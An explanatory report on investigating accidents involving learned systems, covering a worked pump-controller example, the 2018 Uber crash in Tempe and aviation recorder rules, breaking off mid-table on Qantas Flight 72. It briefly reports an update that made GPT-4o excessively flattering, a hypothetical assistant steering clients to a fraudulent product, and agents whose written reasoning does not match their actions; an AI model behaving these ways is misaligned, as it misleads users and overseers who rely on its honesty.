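# How investigators reconstruct the decisions of learned control and perception systems after an accident

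## What it takes to explain a learned system's decision

Accident investigators establish how a harmful event, such as a crash or an outage, came about. In aviation, official investigations aim to prevent future accidents rather than to determine individual responsibility, according to *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Investigators of machines have traditionally relied on the machine's design and on whatever record it left of its last minutes. Where a computer ran the machine, the design included a program, and an investigator could in principle find the rule in it that produced a given action.

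Many machines now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Self-driving cars are the most familiar example, but engineers can also build controllers for pumps, aircraft or power lines this way. Without written rules to consult, investigators have to explain what the component did on a particular day using records of its inputs and experiments on a preserved copy.

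### From sensor to command

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the work of an automated car into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a delivery van starts to pull out of a parking bay ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. The perception system turns the data into a list of objects with labels, positions and speeds. The van might appear as a vehicle 30 metres ahead, moving left at 1 metre per second. The prediction stage estimates where the van will be over the next few seconds, partly from its tracking history (its stored past positions). Planning picks a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted position, and control converts the plan into brake and steering commands.

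Learned and hand-written steps alternate along this chain. Neural networks, which are large formulas whose numerical parameters come from training, usually do the labelling. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study in which Peng and colleagues counted 28 neural networks in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Some of the networks fed others, and ordinary code between them discarded invalid outputs and corrected imperfect ones. Planners can be hand-written or learned. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) distinguishes rule-based planners, which rely on heuristics or physical models, from planners that imitate human drivers or learn by trial and reward. Control usually uses a hand-written formula to correct deviations from the planned path.

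Some developers no longer divide driving software into separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of code and handled everything from camera images to commands. Many current end-to-end systems still compute structured intermediate results on the way to a plan, such as maps of occupied space (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). An investigator can examine these results if the car recorded them, so Kapse goes somewhat too far in calling end-to-end systems black boxes in which nobody can trace a bad decision to its cause.

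A system built in separate stages is easier to analyze after an accident, but an error in an early stage carries into the later ones. Kapse gives the example of a system that misreads a traffic light, after which a planner that works correctly can still plan a path that leads to a collision. In the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, the problem likewise began in an early stage, when the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian.

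### A pump that opens the wrong valve

An invented machine, much smaller than a car, shows the difficulty with all its numbers. A waterworks has a pump that can send water through valve A into the town's tank or through valve B back to the river. Every four hours a learned controller, the part that turns measurements into commands, picks a valve from three readings: the tank's level L, in per cent of full; the pressure P in the feed pipe, in bar; and the flow F that the town is drawing, in litres per second. Training on two years of human operators' choices has produced a very small neural network:

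s = 0.4 × max(0, L − 90) + 10 × max(0, P − 3.5) − 0.05 × F

Here max(0, x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The controller opens B if s is above zero, and A if not.

At 02:00 one night it opens B, just after a watchman has read 40 per cent off the gauge painted on the tank's wall. The tank holds 400,000 litres and the town is drawing 12 litres a second, so the remaining 160,000 litres run out at about 05:40 and the taps go dry.

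Two different faults could have caused this. The level sensor may have stuck at its ten o'clock value of 95 per cent. Or all three sensors may have been reading correctly, and debris in the feed pipe had raised the pressure from 3.1 bar to 3.6, which the pipe normally reaches only when the tank is nearly full. By morning there is no trace of either fault, because the sensor passes its test and the first flush of the pipe has washed away any debris.

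| | Stuck level sensor | Debris in the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tank level | 40% | 40% |
| Logged level, L | 95% | 40% |
| Logged pressure, P | 3.1 bar | 3.6 bar |
| Logged flow, F | 12 l/s | 12 l/s |
| Score, s | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Command log | 02:00, open valve B | 02:00, open valve B |

If a learned controller spills water from a tank that a watchman measured at 40 per cent full, the sensor may have reported too high a level, or the controller may have received the correct level and spilled the water anyway. The command log and the watchman's reading would be the same in both cases, so only the logged inputs can show the investigator which one happened. The two faults need different remedies, because a new sensor will not fix a controller that spills water when it has correctly measured the tank as low.

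Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, find the same difficulty in AI systems generally. In their hypothetical case, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator who has only the outputs can show the pattern but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or its input.

### Why the source code is not enough

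The pump's program takes about two lines to compute s and compare it with zero. Those lines don't show that a pressure of 3.6 bar is enough to empty a tank, because that depends on the numbers 10 and 3.5, which came from training. Real systems also keep what was learned in training separate from the source code. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) describes how a software module typically holds the model as a binary file, while the surrounding source code loads the model, runs it and prepares its inputs and outputs.

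An investigator can read the parameters of a five-parameter model and calculate its output by hand. The neural networks in a car may have many millions of parameters, arranged in layers, and a single parameter seldom means anything alone. EASA concedes that even its proposed assurance process for learned components may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

An investigator needs the exact input, internal state, model version and output from the moment of the accident. The input must be exact because rounding can change the result when the controller is rerun. With the tank at 40 per cent and the town drawing 12 litres a second, the pump controller's choice changes at 3.56 bar. A log that rounded pressures to the nearest half bar would store 3.5 for the debris case, and rerunning the controller on that figure would return valve A. Internal state is whatever a system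 carries over from earlier inputs, such as a car's tracking history. The pump controller has none, but if it averaged the pressure over the past hour, the 02:00 readings alone would not reproduce its choice.

The version is the easiest of these to lose. Suppose the waterworks retrains its controller the following week and the number 10 becomes 2, while the source code stays the same. The debris readings now give s = −0.4 and valve A, so an investigator who tested the new version would wrongly clear the old one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration behind it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would include the exact version in every incident report, along with the random seeds and similar settings, because some systems draw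 random numbers as they run and can answer the same input differently. Investigators can check a reconstruction against the recorded output, and if the two differ, something is missing from the record.

### Four questions and their evidence

Investigators need separate evidence to establish what the system did, which step went wrong, what would have changed the outcome, and why the learned step behaved as it did. People discussing an accident easily confuse these four questions.

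Investigators can find what the system did in its log, the time-stamped record it writes as it runs. EASA asks for recordings that let accident investigators accurately reconstruct the sequence of an AI-based system's inputs and outputs. This request may become binding on manufacturers, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the outline of its rulemaking on AI, uses the concept paper as its basis. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported the first regulatory proposal in November 2025. Ezell and colleagues want inputs and outputs recorded for every component, not only for the system as a whole. Investigators must still interpret even a complete log, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, note that researchers lack a standard way of analysing the logs of AI systems.

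The investigator finds the step that went wrong by comparing what each stage received and produced with independent evidence about the world, and then checks the suspect stage by replay. Open-loop replay means feeding recorded inputs to the software again without letting its new outputs change what happens next. Given 95 per cent, 3.1 bar and 12 litres a second, the preserved pump controller opens B again, as its operators had always done when the tank was nearly full. The watchman reported 40 per cent, so the error lies in the sensor. In the debris case the readings agree with the world and the replay still returns B. The error therefore lies in the learned step, even though the controller did not cause the debris, because it had a correct level reading. The replay cannot show whether the waterworks should have expected the controller to cope with debris, which is a question about the design.

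A counterfactual test is a rerun with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Replacing either the stuck reading of 95 per cent with the true 40 or the 3.6 bar reading with the usual 3.1 lowers s to −0.6, and the controller opens A. The original command therefore depended on both readings. Open-loop replay cannot show whether opening A at 02:00 would have kept the town's taps from running dry, because it would still feed the controller the next logged readings, taken at 06:00 from an empty tank.

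Closed-loop resimulation reruns a recorded event in a simulator where the software's new actions change what follows. Say that a clear pipe delivers 15 litres a second and the obstructed one 9, and that demand stays steady. With a true level reading in the stuck-sensor case, valve A opens and the simulated tank stands at about 51 per cent at 06:00. The debris case offers two things to change. Without the debris the tank again reaches 51 per cent; with the debris still there and valve A forced open, it sinks to 29 per cent, and the taps still run. The debris and the controller's choice are therefore both but-for causes, events without which the outcome would not have happened, and the test does not rank them. (It also fails where a second cause stood ready to produce the same harm, a gap that formal definitions of actual cause try to close.)

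Research on driving software gives some idea of how far to trust such reruns. *DriveE2E* (2025) classifies them by what moves the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In open-loop replay, both the traffic's movements and the observations come from the log. In the usual closed loop, algorithms move the traffic and a simulator generates the views. *DriveE2E* combines simulated views with traffic that follows its recorded paths and so cannot react to the car. Guan and colleagues conclude that open-loop replay cannot establish whether a car would have recovered from its own errors, and that a closed-loop result does not necessarily carry over to real roads.

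Small differences also grow over time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes a snowball effect, in which a deviation that is harmless over four seconds leads to failure over a route of several minutes. It also reports that the same model's driving score varied by about 5 points between runs with different random seeds. In *RECAST* (2026), researchers kept the planner fixed but changed how the simulator drew the other vehicles, and the outcomes changed, so the simulator itself may cause a simulated failure. Investigators would do well to simulate the unaltered accident several times first, and to test counterfactuals only if the simulator reproduces the logged events.

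None of these tests explains the numbers 10 and 3.5. To find out why the learned step behaved as it did, investigators need to examine its training data, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. In the pump's case, the operators' two years of records contain no hour with the pressure above 3.5 bar and the tank below 80 per cent. The tank fills from below, so the pressure rises with the water level. High pressure had therefore always meant a full tank, and training made either signal sufficient for opening B. Investigators can test this explanation by adding examples of a low tank with high pressure, training again, and checking whether the fault goes away.

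The search is harder in models with millions of parameters. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples most affected a given output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators rather than proof of a cause, because estimates for large models are approximate and sensitive to assumptions. Even full access to a system's records does not guarantee an explanation. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI held all the records but could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, had combined to cause the problem.

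*Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a car keep a history of explanations alongside its actions for accident investigators, though it describes its contribution as mainly theoretical. Such a history would give investigators a useful lead, but it would be a poor substitute for a record of the system's inputs. A pump controller that logged "tank nearly full" each time it opened valve B would have done so under both faults, so the log would not distinguish them. Ezell and colleagues add that the reasoning AI agents write out does not always match the process that produced their actions.

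The kinds of evidence differ in how long they last and who holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that training data and parameters are the most stable evidence of a fault's origin and often the most informative, but usually stay with the developer, where the people harmed cannot get them. The momentary inputs and internal state are lost first. At the waterworks, the three readings from 02:00 will be available only if someone arranged beforehand to save them.

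## Tempe, 2018: the Uber test car and its changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing.

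The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to determine the cause. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the agency had never examined a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), tabulates the labels the ADS gave Herzberg and the paths it predicted for her, at intervals as short as a tenth of a second.

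### The last 5.6 seconds

The ADS sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", a label for anything unknown. The predicted path depended on the label. The software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, and combined this goal with the object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

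The table below condenses the NTSB's published table. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and "left lane" means the other through lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
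| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Emergency detected, braking suppressed |
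| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator steers, ADS disengages |

Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead when the radar first detected her, and she was walking from left to right, towards the car's lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel up the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so the ADS took no action to avoid her. The car slowed slightly in the last seconds because it was due to turn right at the next intersection. At 1.5 seconds she was already partly in the car's lane, and the ADS planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

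Uber had programmed the ADS to treat a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), a rate called jerk. When the ADS detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, a step known as action suppression. This gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after that second, the ADS braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

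In Tempe the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it, when the ADS could not prevent the collision within its limits. According to NTSB, the system was designed to give no alert when suppression began, and the alert sounded only after suppression ended. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that the operator received an alert when suppression began. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The data do not show whether the planned slowdown had started before she took control.

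### When the car had to start braking

The braking limits and the recorded speed are enough to estimate the last moment when the ADS could have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. This calculation is this report's, not the NTSB's.

The car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.94 metres per second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Over that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second, and it covers

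19.94 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.6 metres.

The remaining speed is 15.04 metres per second. Stopping from there at full allowed braking takes another 15.04² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.2 metres, bringing the total to about 42 metres. At 19.94 metres per second a car covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin that long before impact. Allowing for the car's slight slowing before the turn moves this back by roughly a tenth of a second.

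When the last chance of a full stop passed, the ADS was labelling Herzberg a bicycle, as it did from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and predicting that she would continue up the left lane. Frequent relabelling had left the software without her earlier positions, but by then it had about half a second of tracking history under a single label and still predicted the wrong path.

The goal attached to the label is the more likely reason for this part of the failure, since the software assigned a bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. The NTSB names three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software never identified her as a pedestrian, it did not carry tracking history over when the label changed, and it had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB does not rank these reasons, and it cautions that path prediction drew on many more factors than the table lists.

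The car might also have avoided the collision without stopping, by slowing early enough to pass behind Herzberg as she moved. But removing only the one-second suppression would probably not have been enough. The same limits and the recorded speeds imply that a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have struck her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak for most of the remaining time.

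### Where the record came from

Uber supplied nearly everything in the table. It gave investigators data on the car's 39 minutes on public roads and a summary of the events before the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports that preceded the final one, adds that investigators asked Uber for a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators examined the sensor systems' output and built the timeline from it. The ADS had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

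Volvo's factory-fitted control modules had saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, which provided an independent check on Uber's log. Where the two records overlapped, NTSB found that their data on the car's motion agreed. The labels and predicted paths existed only in Uber's software, so the Volvo data could be used to check the speeds in the table but not the labels.

Investigators could check the operator's statement more thoroughly. She said she had been attending to a tablet that displayed the car's route and let her report events. The tablet's log showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

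Camera recordings can also understate how much a person could have seen. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the car's forward-facing video, where Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing in the road with a bicycle and could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible from that distance, but not that a driver would have noticed her.

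The timings changed during the investigation. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The final figures are 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

Uber and Volvo also took part in the investigation. NTSB admits organizations to its investigations as "parties", and the parties to this one were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. An NTSB investigator chaired the group that examined the automation, and its only other members were the chief of staff of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which covers Uber's safety policies, lists the same Uber manager as the only member besides the chairman.

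Federal regulations describe such investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". An outside investigator could hardly have decoded a developmental system's logs without help from the engineers who built it, but the arrangement also means that the company under investigation prepares the evidence and helps to interpret it. NTSB still criticized parties to the investigation, naming both Uber and the Arizona department among those that had contributed to the crash. However, readers cannot independently confirm from its published account that the playback contained everything the ADS had recorded about Herzberg.

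### The Volvo and Uber simulations

Volvo and Uber each ran a counterfactual test. Volvo tested its own driver-assistance system, City Safety, which warns the driver of an impending collision and then brakes automatically. City Safety was inactive on the night of the crash because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the ADS was engaged. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

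Volvo's engineers simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, City Safety identified her as on a collision course at 50 metres. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations. According to the NTSB, it slowed enough in those 17 for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it struck her at under 10 mph.

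Volvo, which was testing its own product, assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Imperfect detection is the obvious way for such a system to fail at night, and the variations were not a random sample of what she might have done, so the 17 successes do not mean she had an 85 per cent chance of surviving. City Safety was specified to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that until just over a second before impact.

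Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organization, offer some support for Volvo's result. Thatcham ran the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's result is therefore good evidence that leaving City Safety active could have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact, although the exact count of avoided collisions deserves little weight.

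Investigators asked how Uber's changes since the crash would have affected the outcome, so the company ran the sensor data from that night through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. The car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and, according to the NTSB, would not have hit her.

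That leaves ample room. Even under the old braking limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and at 4 seconds before impact it was nearly 80 metres away. The prediction that the new software would have prevented the crash is therefore believable if the label and the predicted path were right. The recorded inputs no longer fit once the simulated car brakes, but the decision that mattered came before that. (How engineers replay a log and change it is the subject of the later section on Waymo.)

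The test is much less informative about which change helped, because the new software included several. It kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, no longer suppressed braking, and had a jerk limit four times as high. The NTSB notes that it also contained "other changes". The final report describes the same test but doesn't mention them.

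The correct label is particularly hard to explain. Keeping the tracking history and allowing for jaywalkers would improve the software's predictions once it had classified Herzberg, but these changes alone would not make it recognize her as a pedestrian. Uber also changed how the system combined sensor data and classified objects, and NTSB does not say which change produced the new label. It also does not say whether Uber's engineers used the recording of the crash while developing the September version. If they did, the software's success on that recording would be weaker evidence of how it would handle another person pushing a bicycle.

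Investigators recorded the version number of the software in the car, but neither of the NTSB reports on the automation describes rerunning that version. An open-loop replay would have shown whether the software produced the same sequence of labels from the preserved data. It would also have provided a baseline for changing one feature at a time, starting with the tracking history.

### The operator and the official cause

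The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

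Another counterfactual supports this finding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg within the area that an attentive driver would normally scan. NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and react in time to prevent the crash. This estimate is probably too low, because NTSB appears to have counted back the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop under maximum braking instead of using its stopping distance. A car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so a driver's last chance to brake probably came about a second later than the estimate implies.

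The contributing factors NTSB cited included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving group had no standalone operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

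The agency attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the ADS and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", IndustryWeek reported. The agency also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

NTSB (2019) does not list the ADS itself as a cause. Only one of its 19 findings mentions classification, and there the agency criticizes Uber for failing to manage the risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly. In December 2019 the agency issued six recommendations, for safety self-assessments, state review of applications to test automated cars, and a safety management system at Uber. It did not recommend better data recording or an explanation of the classifier's behaviour.

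These priorities make sense for an agency whose job is to prevent accidents. Experimental software will make mistakes, and an attentive operator or the City Safety system, had it been active, might have saved Herzberg whatever caused the wrong labels. The recommendations also apply to companies whose classifiers have different faults. But they only help if there is another safeguard to improve. Nobody supervises the waterworks' pump at 02:00, so an investigator there could not treat the learned controller's misjudgement as an expected limitation for someone else to catch.

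### Why the labels changed

The technical findings explain how changing labels contributed to the ADS's failure to predict Herzberg's path, but not why the classifier changed its labels. The label changes were only part of the problem, because the ADS also predicted the wrong path during the full second in which it consistently classified her as a bicycle. NTSB mentions machine learning only in passing and does not identify which parts of the software were hand-written and which Uber had trained. The lane-following goals, the discarding of tracking history and the one-second suppression period look like rules that programmers wrote, and the classifier was very probably a learned component, but both are inferences.

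The NTSB gives two conflicting explanations for why the ADS never labelled her a pedestrian. In its factual section, it attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, since the design did not allow for jaywalkers. In its analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the missing label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

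Press coverage in November 2019 gave the crosswalk explanation. Fortune (2019) wrote that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers, and IEEE Spectrum wrote that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. The explanation in the analysis fits the rest of the design better. The software could predict that someone it continually labelled a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, which would have been useless if it could never label anyone a pedestrian there.

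Even a strict crosswalk rule could explain only the missing pedestrian label, not the repeated switching between vehicle and other or the change to bicycle at 2.6 seconds. At the public meeting on the cause, Sumwalt said the system "waffled" (quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman*), but the remark doesn't explain why the labels switched.

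The changing labels have several plausible explanations. Uber's training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles, especially side-on and at night. The classifier may have scored two labels almost equally, so that small differences between successive lidar scans changed the result. Or the fault may have been in the rules for combining sensors, which gave some tracking methods priority over others and favoured recent observations. That would put the fault partly outside the learned component, although every label from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards came from the lidar.

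To choose among these, an investigator would need the classifier's score for every label at each step, not just the winning label. Nearly equal scores would suggest that the classifier was uncertain. If "bicycle" scored consistently high but the final label did not reflect this, that would suggest a problem in the rules for combining sensors. The training data would show how often people pushing bicycles appeared in it and how they were labelled. The later section on Waymo and school buses describes this kind of search in detail. With the preserved software, investigators could test the bicycle's effect more directly by removing its lidar points from the recording and running the crash-night version again. If the software then labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, the bicycle would be a but-for cause of the wrong label.

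## Flight recorders, ICAO rules and Qantas Flight 72

In Tempe, Uber's software was the only source for the labels and predicted paths, and no rule had required the car to store them independently. Airliners are subject to much stricter rules, which specify before any accident who will investigate and what the aircraft must record. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes these rules as annexes to a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. Annex 13 covers accident investigation, and Annex 6 covers aircraft operation, including recorders. Several proposals for investigating robots and AI systems copy these rules.

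### Who investigates an air accident

The sole objective of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents and incidents. The paragraph setting out this objective, quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability. Courts and insurers deal with those questions separately. The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* is the thirteenth (2024).

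The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, though it may delegate the work to another country. If the accident happened outside any country's territory, the country that registered the aircraft leads. The countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, design and manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, who has access to the evidence and may attend the readout of the recorders. Manufacturers and airlines take part as advisers to these representatives, whereas Uber joined the Tempe investigation as a party. Countries whose citizens were among the victims have narrower rights. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, their experts may visit the scene, see the factual information the lead country releases, and receive the final report.

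Annex 13 also bars the investigating country from releasing cockpit voice recordings, cockpit images or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation, such as a prosecution, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Without that protection, crews would have good reason to resist cockpit microphones, and witnesses to keep quiet.

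The annex does not define "cockpit voice recordings" or "airborne image recordings". IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, points out that each country therefore decides which onboard recordings to protect. The federation wants protection for any recording made in the cockpit, whatever device produced it. Video that a learned system captures for its own use, for example to find the runway, may or may not be protected.

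### What a flight recorder keeps

A flight data recorder stores a fixed list of measurements, called parameters. Annex 6 requires at least 82 of them on aeroplanes above 5,700 kg if the manufacturer applied for approval of the type in 2023 or later. These parameters include altitude, airspeed, engine power and the positions of the controls. The recorder reads each parameter at a set rate. Vertical acceleration changes quickly and needs 16 readings a second on these new types, while parameters that change more slowly need one reading a second or fewer. In the FAA's *Investigative Technologies final report*, a US advisory committee recommended the same list for new aircraft types.

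The flight data recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of data. The UK CAA's *SPO.IDE.A.145 Flight data recorder* sets the same minimum and requires that investigators be able to match the data accurately with what the crew saw on their instruments. Cockpit voice recorders long kept only two hours of sound. Annex 6 now requires 25 hours on aeroplanes above 27,000 kg that received their first certificate of airworthiness in 2022 or later, and SKYbrary's *Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* describes a European rule with the same weight limit and duration.

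The recorder's memory has to survive the crash. ED-112A, the technical standard behind the ICAO list, includes tests with a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and 30 days under the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. Its successor, ED-112B, has separate parts for recording images and the interface between crew and machine, according to GlobalSpec's *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023). The American committee advised against adopting ED-112B because ICAO had not yet adopted it.

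A flight recorder's raw data are a stream of bits. To interpret them, investigators need the documentation for that aircraft, which shows which bits hold the airspeed, for example, and in what units. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit (AAIU, 2025) raised this problem in a safety recommendation to the European regulator, EASA. EASA replied in January 2026 that it already knew of the problem, and that a 2019 rule proposal had aimed to ensure that investigators could convert raw data into flight parameters. The problem would be worse for a learned system, because its internal values have no standard names or units.

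### The dive of Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers pushed the nose down. Programmers had written all the software involved, with no part learned from data, and the aircraft behaved as designed.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reported that it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later.

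Australia led the investigation because the aircraft was registered there and was over international waters at the time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) worked with investigators from France, where Airbus is based, and from the United States, where the manufacturer of the suspect navigation equipment was based (ATSB 2008). The final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), appeared more than three years after the accident.

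The A330 has three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which supply its other systems with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they calculate that a stall is near.

The flight data recorder showed that one ADIRU began sending brief false values, or spikes, two minutes before the first dive. The other two units kept reporting normal flight, so investigators knew which readings were wrong. The recorder also stored the positions of the pilots' sidesticks and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose. This let investigators distinguish the pilots' commands from the computers'.

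### How the spikes passed the filter

A single false reading should have had no effect. The computers compared the angle from each unit with the median of all three, then normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those two was too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a unit stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.

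The filter failed when two short spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The example in the table uses a true angle of 2 degrees and spikes of 50.6 degrees, the value seen on Flight 72. The duration of the first spike is invented.

| Time | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2° | 2° | 2° (current average) |
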